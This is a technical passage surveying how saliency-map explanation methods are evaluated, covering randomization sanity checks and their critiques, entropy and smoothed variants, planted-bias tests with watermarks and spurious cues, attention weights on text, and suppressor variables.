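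"Confounder" is a slightly misleading name for the task's role. A confounder would have to influence whether the tester uses the trained or the random network, but in a sanity check the tester uses both on the same image. The task instead changes how much the two networks' maps differ, which statisticians call effect modification. The maps may therefore be nearly identical on one task but still differ on another.

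Yona and Greenfeld tested this with their own tasks, comparing guided backpropagation, which had failed the original checks, with the gradient, which had passed. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of an MNIST digit with probability ½ and trained a network to tell whole digits from damaged ones, which it did perfectly. They then computed guided backpropagation maps for whole digits, which occur in both this task and the standard one. The map for a network trained to name the digit was close to that of a random network, but the map for the network trained to detect damage was very different.

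Every digit is intact in the standard task, but only half are in the modified one. If both tasks are equally likely beforehand, an intact digit is therefore twice as likely to come from the standard task, so the formula gives the standard task a weight of ⅔ and the modified task a weight of ⅓. If the difference is about zero for the standard task, Λ(x) is about a third of the difference for the modified task, which is clearly not zero.

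In another task, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image. They trained one network to identify what was added and another to name the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy on test images. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Both maps differed visibly from the random network's map.

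For a task with photographs, Yona and Greenfeld split ten ImageNet classes into two groups of five. The first group included espresso, banana and gondola, and the second included baboon, payphone and cauliflower. Each new image combined one photograph from each group, in random positions, and its label was always the class from the first group. A network could therefore ignore the baboon in a picture of an espresso and a baboon. They took a ResNet-18, a small image classifier already trained on photographs, and trained it further on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso. The maps for a random network and for the ResNet-18 without the extra training highlighted both photographs.

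The gradient also highlighted the right object in the last two tasks, so both methods passed.

### What the new tasks show about guided backpropagation

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is completely insensitive to the model. A method that ignored the network could not highlight the digit for one network and the rectangle for another in the same image. The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, but a few clear counterexamples are enough to disprove total insensitivity. The results also agree with Adebayo and colleagues' correction to their own results, which showed that randomizing the lower layers does distort the maps.

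The experiments don't show that guided backpropagation is safe to use on ordinary images. On MNIST and ImageNet, randomizing the network changed the gradient map much more than the guided backpropagation map, even with the same images and networks. If the task alone had kept the maps similar, the gradient maps should have stayed similar too. Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the image when the filters are random, which gives a reason for the difference that doesn't depend on the choice of task.

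The new tasks may also have been easy for guided backpropagation because its maps depend on what the convolutional filters respond to. A network that has learned to ignore baboons may have filters that respond less to them, so the baboon would disappear from the map. If a network's fault were only in its top layers, the map might not change, and a user debugging the network would miss the fault.

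A stricter test would be to train one network to name both the digit and the added shape, then produce a map for each answer. Yona and Greenfeld used a separate network for each question, so guided backpropagation only had to distinguish between two sets of filters. Sixt and colleagues found that its maps hardly change with the class being explained, so in the stricter test it might highlight both objects for either answer.

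Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with a method that is independent of it. But their results lead them to worry that a carefully run sanity check may be too easy to pass, since it gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation. They suggest comparing methods on one task at a time, using artificial tasks like theirs in which the experimenter knows what a correct map should highlight.

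### The same method on other models

The result of a sanity check can also depend on the kind of data. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the parameter randomization test on Inception, an image classifier, and on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to label movie-review sentences as positive or negative. They used integrated gradients in its usual form and without the factor x − x′, which leaves only the average gradient along the path.

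On photographs, the version without this factor produced maps that looked random from the third randomized layer on, while the usual version still showed the object. SSIM between the original and randomized maps was about twice as high for the usual version, which indicates how much of the similarity came from the image itself.

On text, both versions passed. After randomization, the typical cosine similarity with the original explanation was close to zero. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, and integrated gradients scores every number in the list. Kokhlikyan and colleagues added these scores up to get one per token, so positive and negative scores could cancel. The lists also have no visible layout, unlike an image with the outline of a bird.

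The contrast between images and text comes partly from the choice of measure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also calculated rank correlations for the image maps, and these fell almost to zero once the last layer was randomized, whether or not the maps were multiplied by the input. Integrated gradients therefore passed on both images and text when judged by rank correlation, and did poorly on images only when judged by SSIM or by the appearance of the maps. They recommend comparing each explanation with a version that leaves out the multiplication by the input, which takes little computation and shows how much of a map is a copy of the image.

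Results can also differ between models that do the same job. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object in a photograph and name it. They randomized each detector's weights and judged the resulting maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map looked like an edge detector's output or had changed in texture. A higher score, up to a maximum of 7, means the map was more sensitive to the weights.

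| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad to either method made no difference to the scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the attribution method.

The details make that conclusion less general. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to alter, so the method's top score there is a score for the ordinary gradient. Randomized versions of Faster R-CNN produced maps with a checkerboard pattern. The pattern moved around the image, but SSIM stayed high because the checkerboards looked much alike. The scores also rest on subjective judgments of only 15 images.

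Padmanabhan and colleagues were inconsistent about what counts as failing. When discussing the similarity scores, they wrote that all the methods passed the parameter randomization test because the maps had changed in some way. In their conclusion, they wrote that only EfficientDet-D0 passed both the parameter and label randomization tests. But they had run the label randomization test only on a version of SSD trained to find marine debris in sonar images, where every method passed, and not on EfficientDet-D0 or Faster R-CNN.

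In that label randomization test, how much the maps changed depended on the object. The integrated gradients map for a chain changed substantially, while other maps changed mainly in texture and the size of their scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the checks for every combination of model and attribution method, and for each class the model can detect.

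## Does a better sanity-check score mean a better explanation?

A better sanity-check score does not mean a better explanation, because the method whose maps change most when a network is randomized may simply be the noisiest. Binder and colleagues concluded this after finding that the parameter randomization test and the occlusion test rank attribution methods very differently.

### Two tests that disagree

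They ran both tests on three image classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the occlusion test, they selected the 30 patches in each photograph that had the highest average saliency scores. They replaced these one by one with patches from a blurred copy and recorded how far the class probability fell. A blurred patch loses its texture but keeps its colors, so the altered photograph looks less unnatural than one with black squares.

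Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better at this than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but they did worse in the parameter randomization test. The reversal surprised Binder and colleagues because the two tests are so alike, with one damaging the image step by step and the other damaging the network.

The same conflict appears in *Playing the network backward*. On VGG-16, a version of LRP had the best occlusion results, but its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.341 with the originals after full randomization.

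### How noise earns a good score

In the sanity check, low similarity between the original map and the randomized one counts as good. Binder and colleagues' first argument starts from the formula for SSIM in one small window of the two maps:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) × (2σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two maps' average scores in the window, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of those scores. The covariance, σ₁₂, is positive if the two maps tend to be high in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero.

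For two maps of unrelated random noise, the covariance is zero on average, which reduces the second fraction to C₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂). If the scores run from 0 to 1 with a variance of 0.04 in each map, and C₂ has its usual value of 0.0009, the fraction is 0.011. The first fraction is never greater than 1, so SSIM is at most 0.011. Two maps with no information about the network or the image therefore get an almost perfect result on the sanity check. Binder and colleagues prove that if the covariance is not negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero.

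Noise also improves the score of a method whose maps do contain information. Suppose the maps before and after randomization have a covariance of 0.032, which makes the second fraction 0.80. Adding unrelated noise that doubles both variances leaves the covariance the same but lowers the fraction to 0.40. The method now looks far more sensitive to the weights, although only the noise has changed.

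This favors the gradient, because gradients in deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise. Gradient times input also has this noise. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad have less of it because they average many gradients. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of randomizing the network from the amount of noise in the maps.

Other measures of similarity have the same weakness. Two unrelated noise maps have a rank correlation of about 0, which is again the best possible result unless the correlation is negative. Binder and colleagues also tried the mean squared difference between the maps, after dividing each map by the square root of its average squared score. On that measure, unrelated maps whose scores average zero differ by 2, the maximum without negative correlation. In their experiments, the gradient and integrated gradients methods scored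 close to 2.

### What survives when the top layers are random

The second argument is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network in place, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same. Until the last stage of the cascade, the network consists of learned lower layers, φ, and random upper layers, g:

f(x) = g(φ(x))

If φ does not respond to a pixel, changing that pixel cannot change f(x), whatever the weights in g are. A faithful map gives the pixel a score of 0 both before and after randomization, so the two maps agree there.

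To illustrate this, Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomized the later layers five times. The LRP maps continued to highlight a person's face and hat, the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course, while the lake and grass stayed irrelevant. A map of the activity at layer 12 alone had a similar pattern. LRP is one of the disputed methods, so these pictures are weaker evidence than the logical argument, which applies to any faithful method.

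Some networks preserve even more. A ResNet contains skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. If only that layer has random weights, the network is approximately a sum of two parts:

f(x) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

A depends on the random weights θ, but B, which comes through the skip connection, does not. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34 and found that the scores of all 1,000 classes before and after were clearly correlated, so the network still computed much of what it had before. The LRP map stayed largely the same, and nearly all the change was in the part that had passed through the random weights. A method could produce less similar maps here only by leaving out B or adding noise, and either would make it less faithful.

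Even without skip connections, the units that were most active before randomization will probably still contribute most afterward. Suppose a unit with random weights receives input from two groups of units, and every activation in the strong group is at least K times as large as any in the weak group. The random weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0, so each group's weighted sum does too, but the strong group's sum varies much more. The ratio of two such sums follows a Cauchy distribution, which has a simple formula for its tail. If the strong group's sum is positive, the probability that the weak group's sum is at least as large is no more than

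P = ½ − (1/π) arctan(K √(n₁/n₂))

where n₁ is the number of units in the strong group and n₂ the number in the weak group. For groups of equal size and a fivefold gap, this is ½ − arctan(5)/π, or about 6%.

The bound is looser when weak units outnumber strong ones, rising to 12% with four times as many weak units and to 25% with 25 times as many. Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities for three trained classifiers from their activity on 1,000 images and found them fairly low.

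The theorem concerns the network's activity, not its saliency map. To connect the two, Binder and colleagues consider methods that give higher scores to inputs that make larger positive contributions, including gradient times input, Shapley values and one version of LRP. The gradient lacks this property because it measures sensitivity instead of contribution. This difference may explain part of the gradient's advantage in the sanity check, but it does not make the gradient a better or worse explanation.

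These arguments explain how a faithful method could produce similar maps for a working network and a broken one. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy on ImageNet dropped to about 0.1%, the level of guessing, as soon as the first layer was randomized. So a network can lose all its ability to classify and still respond to the same parts of an image.

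However, these arguments do not account for Sixt and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation's maps barely change when a different class is explained, because comparing maps across classes involves no random weights.

### A yes-or-no test

Binder and colleagues accept Adebayo and colleagues' principle that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they object to ranking methods by how much it changes. They recommend using the check alongside other kinds of evaluation, as a yes-or-no test of whether randomizing the weights changes the explanation at all.

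In this form, the test is very easy to pass. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods, including guided backpropagation, and every method's maps changed to some degree, so all ten passed.

The occlusion test, which started the dispute, is not a reliable measure of explanation quality either. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that it produces partly implausible images and that its results depend on how the tester alters the images. They prefer it mainly because it does not change the trained network, whereas randomization produces a network that nobody would deploy.

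*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random noise in a comparison of attribution methods on ImageNet. The paper attributes the fall in the class score when pixels are covered partly to the information in those pixels and partly to how isolated they are. A speckled map can therefore score well because covering the pixels it marks damages the image everywhere.

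*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) compares twelve versions of the occlusion test. They differ in what replaces the removed pixels, whether the most or least important pixels are removed first, and whether the tester retrains the network. Their rankings of explanation methods agreed more when the tester estimated the removed pixels from their neighbors, with some noise, than when the tester replaced them all with one fixed value.

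Occlusion can also penalize a faithful map when the evidence is spread across the image. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of an aerial photograph of mostly farmland, where the network could still recognize the class from the fields that remained after occlusion. It was 98% certain that the picture showed farmland after the top-ranked 10% of pixels were removed, and 64% certain after 50% were removed.

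Binder and colleagues replaced whole patches, which avoids the problem of isolated pixels. But blurring changes patches with a lot of texture the most, and guided backpropagation tends to highlight edges. An edge detector might do well in their test for the same reason. They compared only attribution methods and did not test an edge detector, so it is unclear how much of guided backpropagation's lead came from reflecting what the network computes.

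### Averaging out the noise

Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first deals with noise by comparing averaged maps. The tester makes N noisy copies of the image, computes a map for each copy with the original network (eᵢ) and with the randomized one (êᵢ), and measures the similarity of the two averages:

Smoothed score = SSIM( (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ , (1/N) Σᵢ êᵢ )

They tried up to 300 copies and recommend 50, since adding more changed the results little. They also randomized the network from the bottom up, which destroys the strong activations at their source. Every method's maps changed more this way, including those of guided backpropagation and the positive-only version of LRP, which had hardly changed in the usual order. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

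If noise had been improving the gradient methods' sanity-check scores, averaging should make those scores worse, and it did. The similarity between their original and randomized maps rose sharply, while it barely changed for guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains just a small part of the gap, or averaging 50 maps removes only some of the noise.

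Averaging also changes what the test evaluates. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps in the same way, so the smoothed test of the gradient is effectively a test of SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and add that removing the noise may give unrepresentative results, because people who use the gradient see maps that still contain the noise.

### Does rising entropy measure faithfulness?

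The second repair does away with the similarity measure. It compares the complexity of the map before randomization, e, with its complexity after the whole network is random, ê:

Entropy score = (H(ê) − H(e)) / H(e)

To calculate the entropy H, the tester sorts a map's scores into 100 bins of equal width, finds the fraction p of the pixels in each bin, and computes

H = −Σ p ln p, over all bins

H is 0 if every pixel falls into the same bin and ln 100, or about 4.61, if the pixels fill all 100 bins evenly. Suppose 90% of the pixels in the trained network's map share one bin, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 99. H is then about 0.78. If the randomized network's map fills all the bins evenly, the entropy score is (4.61 − 0.78) / 0.78, or about 4.9. The score is based on the idea that a random network's output is less certain than a trained network's, so a faithful explanation of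 the random network's output should contain less information.

As a control, Hedström and colleagues included a random attribution, which ignores the network and gives every pixel a random number between 0 and 1. Its entropy is about 4.61 both before and after randomization, so its entropy score is about 0. The random attribution ranked lower on this test than on the original one in every setting they compared, which is an improvement, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below it.

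The entropy test also reversed one of the best-known results of the original sanity checks by ranking guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was consistently best across the networks and datasets.

To find out which test was most reliable, Hedström and colleagues perturbed the images or weights slightly and then severely. A reliable test's results should stay about the same after a slight perturbation and change after a severe one. They combined the outcomes into a reliability score from 0 to 1 for each test on each of 16 combinations of network, dataset and attribution methods.

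| Test | Average reliability | Combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0 |
| Smoothed | 0.62 | 7 |
| Entropy | 0.65 | 9 |

The repairs helped only slightly, and many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. A test can also give consistent results while measuring something other than explanation quality.

Rising entropy probably does not measure faithfulness. Entropy depends on how many pixels have each score, not on where those pixels are, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves its entropy unchanged. If randomizing the network moved the highlighted region from a dog to the snow behind it without changing the distribution of scores, the entropy score would be 0, even though the explanation had changed completely.

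A method can also get a high entropy score without being faithful. For example, a program could draw the outline of the main object when the network is confident and random static when it is not. The outline has low entropy and the static has high entropy, so the program would score very well. But it would draw the same outline for two confident networks that relied on different parts of the image.

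The upper limit is hard to interpret too. Hedström and colleagues note that no method's maps reached the theoretical limit of randomness, which they say would indicate perfect faithfulness. That limit is an entropy of 4.61, which requires scores spread evenly over the bins. Noise from a normal distribution clusters around its average, and its entropy in a map of 224 by 224 pixels would be about 3.9, so a method could return pure noise for a random network and still fall short of the limit.

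Complexity also has more than one definition. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* uses the histogram entropy test alongside a measure that treats each pixel's share of the total score as a probability and computes the entropy of those shares. A map that gives every pixel the same score has an entropy of 0 by the first measure but the highest possible complexity by the second. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) measures noise more directly by adapting classical noise estimators to saliency maps. Less noise does not guarantee more faithfulness either. The paper's method was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, but led by only 0.44% on occlusion-type tests.

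### Methods designed to pass

Once researchers treat a test as a standard, they can design methods to pass it. Gupta and Arora (2019) did this in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* by modifying gradient times input, a method that leaves the object visible even when the network is random.

They noticed that the maps for different classes overlap heavily. For a handwritten 3, the digit was visible in the maps for "5" and "7" as well as the one for "3". Their method, competitive gradient times input, computes a map for every class and compares the scores at each pixel. The map for the predicted class keeps a positive score only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. The method sets all other pixels to 0.

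With random weights, every class has the same chance of giving a pixel the highest score. Gupta and Arora reason that with k classes, the predicted class loses a pixel with probability 1 − 1/k, or 99.9% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their rule also lets a class keep a pixel by giving it the lowest negative score, so the fraction of pixels kept is closer to 2/k, but the map is still almost blank.

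The experiments matched this prediction. When Gupta and Arora randomized any layer of VGG-19, the competitive map of a bird nearly disappeared. Adding competition to LRP removed much of the bird from the map on VGG-16. In the label randomization test, the competitive map no longer showed the handwritten 3.

Gupta and Arora give two reasons why competition doesn't also erase a trained network's map. The predicted class's score is often two to four times as high as the others, which gives its map an advantage. They also suggest that if each class's score is concentrated on 20% of the pixels, two classes will compete for only 4% of them. But that estimate is for one competing class, and on ImageNet the predicted class has 999 competitors.

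Competition makes the maps more useful in one respect, because a person could now tell the working network from the broken one. But the broken network's map goes blank because random numbers rarely beat many others, which would happen even if the trained network's map kept the wrong pixels. Gupta and Arora judged the trained network's maps by eye and found them comparable in quality to those made without competition.

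The competition also changes what a map means. Suppose a pixel on a cat's ear adds 5 to the score for "Persian cat" and 6 to the score for "tabby", and the network predicts "Persian cat". The competitive map gives the pixel a 0, even though it raised the predicted class's score. That may be reasonable for someone who wants to know why the network chose one breed over another, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know whether the network used the ear at all.

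The entropy test, a repaired version of the original check, would probably reject competitive gradient times input. The method passes the original check because its map becomes nearly blank when the network is randomized. Almost all the pixels in such a map fall into one bin, so the entropy would fall instead of rise.

Researchers still read too much into a low similarity score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method in which a second network produces the map from the classifier's internal activity. The similarity after randomization was 0.051, and the paper concludes that the maps depend on how the classifier works and not on a shortcut such as outlining the object. But the similarity would also be low if the second network had learned to outline objects from the classifier's internal activity, because randomizing the classifier would scramble that activity and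 ruin the outlines.

Gupta and Arora themselves call for subtler checks, which would disrupt the network less than randomizing a whole layer or shuffling the labels.

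## Why plant a bias in order to test an explanation method?

Randomization checks test whether a map changes when the network changes, but not whether a working network's map highlights the right pixels. Planting a bias lets the experimenter check this, because they know what the network relies on.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. A pretrained Inception network turned each photograph into a list of features, and they trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on those features. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

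The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, which were correct except for a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might use.

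| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no group reassessed the classifier without explanations, so some of it may come from extra time to think. The students also saw no explanations of an unbiased classifier, which could have shown whether LIME highlights snow even when the classifier doesn't rely on it. Later planted-bias tests were designed to address limitations like these.

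### The argument for planting

The argument has three steps:

1. To mark an explanation, a tester has to know what the model relies on, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.
2. An experimenter can make a model rely on a chosen cue, and can verify the reliance by adding or removing the cue and watching the output.
3. If a method misses the cue in that model, there is little reason to trust it on models where nobody can check.

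The second step keeps the test from being circular because it doesn't use an attribution method. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue that adding and removing a cue can't replace attribution methods, because it only works for a cue somebody already suspects. People use saliency maps because they can't anticipate every flaw in a dataset.

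Another way to know the right answer is to explain a model simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with product reviews, using classifiers that relied on at most ten words for any review. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. But a method that works on a small decision tree may fail on a deep network.

A failure on a planted cue is stronger evidence than a success, especially if the cue is easy to find. As an invented example, suppose a method good enough to find natural cues would find an easy planted cue, such as a bright tag, 95% of the time. A poor method would find it 60% of the time, because a bright tag tends to stand out in any map. If the method is initially judged equally likely to be good or poor, a success should raise the probability that it is good from 50% to about 61%, while a failure should lower it to about 11%.

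A failure counts this heavily only if the model relied on the cue and the tester was right about what the map should show.

### Creating reliance and checking it

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) make a network rely on a chosen cue by using a "spurious contamination function", a rule that adds the cue to the training images of only one class. In a dataset for estimating age from bones, for example, the rule could paste a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who has not reached puberty. The tag has no medical connection to age, but it now predicts that age group perfectly. The experimenter then trains a network on the altered images in the usual way.

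The network might still ignore the tag, so the experimenter measures its reliance with the spurious score:

Spurious score = P( f(x with cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here x is an image without the cue, f(x) is the class the network predicts for it, and j is the class that had the cue in training. Among images that the network does not already assign to class j, the score is the share that switch to j when the experimenter adds the cue. Adebayo and colleagues count a network as biased if its score is above 0.85. A network counts as normal, and can serve as a control model, if its score is below 0.1 for every class and every cue in the study.

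Suppose a tester has 200 X-rays without tags, and the network classifies 40 of them as pre-puberty. The tester pastes the tag onto the other 160 and runs them through the network again. If 144 of them switch to pre-puberty, the network's score is 144/160 = 0.90, and it counts as biased. If a control model classifies 50 of the same 200 X-rays as pre-puberty, and 6 of the other 150 switch after tagging, its score is 6/150 = 0.04, and it counts as normal. A network in which 80 of 160 switch has a score of 0.50 and counts as neither biased nor normal.

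The tester has to set aside the first 40 or 50 images because they can't switch to a class they are already in. If the tester tagged all 200 X-rays and counted every "pre-puberty" answer, the control model would score (50 + 6)/200 = 0.28 and would no longer count as normal, even though the tag had changed only six answers.

The spurious score counts only changes in the predicted class, so it misses a tag that shifts the network's class scores without changing its prediction. A high spurious score proves that the tag can usually override the rest of the image, but not that the network uses only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless use as ground truth a map that highlights only the tag.

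### Making the cue the only way to succeed

Zhou and colleagues use a stricter procedure, which makes the original image useless for predicting the label. They describe it for two classes. The experimenter keeps each image's label with probability r and flips it otherwise, then adds the cue according to the new label. A network that ignores the cue can't have an expected accuracy above

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

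With r = 0.5, the new labels are random and p* is 50%. If only the images with a positive label get a watermark, a network can reach 100% accuracy, but only by using the watermark. On 200 test images, a network that ignores the watermark has about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 60% right by luck, and practically no chance of getting 95% right.

The mask needs some care, because the absence of a cue can also be evidence. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could look only at the top edge and answer "negative" when nothing is there. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the same mask for both classes, which covers every area that any of the planted changes could affect. To score a map, they add up the sizes of the scores inside the mask, F, and divide by the total for the whole image:

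Attr%(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

A map of random scores gets a value equal to the mask's share of the image. Zhou and colleagues expect a value close to 100% when r = 0.5 and the network is almost perfect.

Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of eight bird species and trained 100 networks from scratch, each on a pair of species that are easy to confuse. Each network had one planted cue: blurring around the edges, a darker center, a stripe of shifted colors, a stripe with random pixels, or a small text watermark. About 70% of the networks reached over 95% accuracy, and the team computed maps for these using the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

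None of the five methods was consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for masks that covered an average of 40% of the image. At those averages, a pixel inside the mask got about 3.3 times the score of a pixel outside it. That is much better than chance, but almost a third of the total went to pixels that had no association with the label. The results also depended on the cue. The maps generally showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they are a poor guide to why a network gave a negative answer.

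As a network's accuracy rises during training, its reliance on the cue must rise too, but in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, only SHAP's scores for the watermark clearly rose. When they made the cues more or less visible, SHAP scored larger watermarks higher, while the other methods showed no consistent trend. This is a drawback in practice, because people most need help with cues they can't easily see.

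The last of these experiments raised r above 0.5, so that the bird again helped to predict the label. The correct share for the cue is then uncertain, but Zhou and colleagues derived a lower limit from Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP. They treat the cue and the rest of the image as two players and the network's accuracy as the payoff. For a perfect network, accuracy is 0.5 with neither player, 1 with the cue alone, 1 with both, and some value a, no greater than r, with the rest of the image alone. Averaged over the two orders in which the players can join, the cue contributes

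½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − a)] = ½ (1.5 − a)

The two contributions add up to 0.5, so the cue's share is 1.5 − a, which is at least 1.5 − r. If 80% of the labels are unchanged (r = 0.8), the cue's share should be at least 70%. The share SHAP gave the watermark fell as r rose, as expected, and the share the gradient gave it stayed near the predicted range on images that had the watermark. For the other cues, even SHAP did not show this trend.

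### The same test on text

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which determine how much each word counts when a network summarizes a sentence. Some researchers read these weights as importance scores. The team gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used these articles, since the labels were otherwise random. The articles make up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, little more than an even share.

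In a variation, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were uninformative. One network put nearly all its attention on the informative articles, which looked like a success, but the pattern did not hold when Zhou and colleagues trained the same design ten more times. Across all 11 networks, the informative articles got an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

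One possible reason is that the network read each review in both directions before it applied attention, so its internal record of each word also contained information about the surrounding words. It could detect that a review contained "the" by attending to the noun that followed. The attention weights may therefore describe the network's later steps accurately, but they are misleading as scores for the words of the review.

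Rationale models did better. They have a selector that picks some of the words and a classifier that receives only those words, so the prediction can't depend on anything else. In the first task, the selected words were nearly always the best possible choice, except that one model at the lowest selection rate tended to pick the first few words of the review. In the second task, one type of model often selected uninformative articles and missed informative ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that the uninformative articles had affected the answer.

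Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers explain a real model, they train a model that has to use a known feature and check that their chosen explanation method highlights it.

### When the model uses the cue and the object

Planting a cue in an image doesn't remove the original evidence for its label, so the image can contain two cues that are each enough to predict it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that matched their labels perfectly, and took the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images was highly accurate when shown the background alone, the animal alone, or both, so a map that highlighted the dog could have been faithful to the network even though the test would have counted it as wrong.

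Cutting the dog out of an image doesn't establish whether the network uses the dog, because the hole is dog-shaped. Zhou and colleagues point out that a map highlighting everything except the animal could mean that the network uses the animal's outline.

Random labels avoid this problem because the animal no longer predicts the label. But they make the task less realistic, because a natural cue usually competes with real evidence, and random labels give the network none to learn from. The spurious score allows a more realistic task but gives less certainty about the mask.

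### Features that help without predicting anything

The correct mask can be in dispute even when everyone knows exactly how the model works. The standard example involves a suppressor variable, a feature that has no association with the label but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues introduced the example in 2014, in a paper on brain imaging. In its simplest form, the label y equals a signal z, which is either 1 or −1, and the model receives two features:

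x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The noise η is independent of the label and averages zero. The second feature alone is useless for predicting y, and the first is useful but noisy. A linear model with weights 1 and −1 predicts perfectly:

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = z + η − η = z

Wilming, Budding and colleagues give a medical version in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). A substance in the body indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by correcting for sex, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes.

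Suppose that z = 1 and η = 3, so the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. Common measures of importance then give these scores:

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | −3 |
| SHAP, treating the features as independent | 4 | −3 |
| Fall in the output when the feature is set to 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Covariance of the feature with the output | 1 | 0 |

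Only the covariance gives x₂ a score of zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proved similar results for a more general version of the model. The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all used statistics of the training data as well as the model. If x₂ recorded the noise at a third of its strength, the model would need a weight of −3 to cancel it, and the gradient would then rank x₂ above the feature that contains all the information.

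Whether those scores are mistakes depends on what "importance" means. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that a method should give a feature a score only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. By that rule, the mask contains only x₁. If a feature is instead important whenever changing it changes the output, the mask contains both features.

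Haufe and colleagues also question whether such a model "uses" x₂ at all, since its output does not vary with the noise. If the noise rises from 3 to 5, the input changes from (4, 3) to (6, 5) and the output is still 1. But if someone edits only the second number, the input becomes (4, 5) and the output falls to −1. Both observations are correct, but the first involves a change in the world that affects both features, while the second involves a change to only one input of the model, as in an occlusion test.

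Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose. They compared one version that breaks the correlations between features with another that keeps them. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they took the features each version ranked highest for an applicant and set them to the average. The predicted risk fell much further with the first version's ranking, so that version would be more useful to someone who wants the model to approve a loan.

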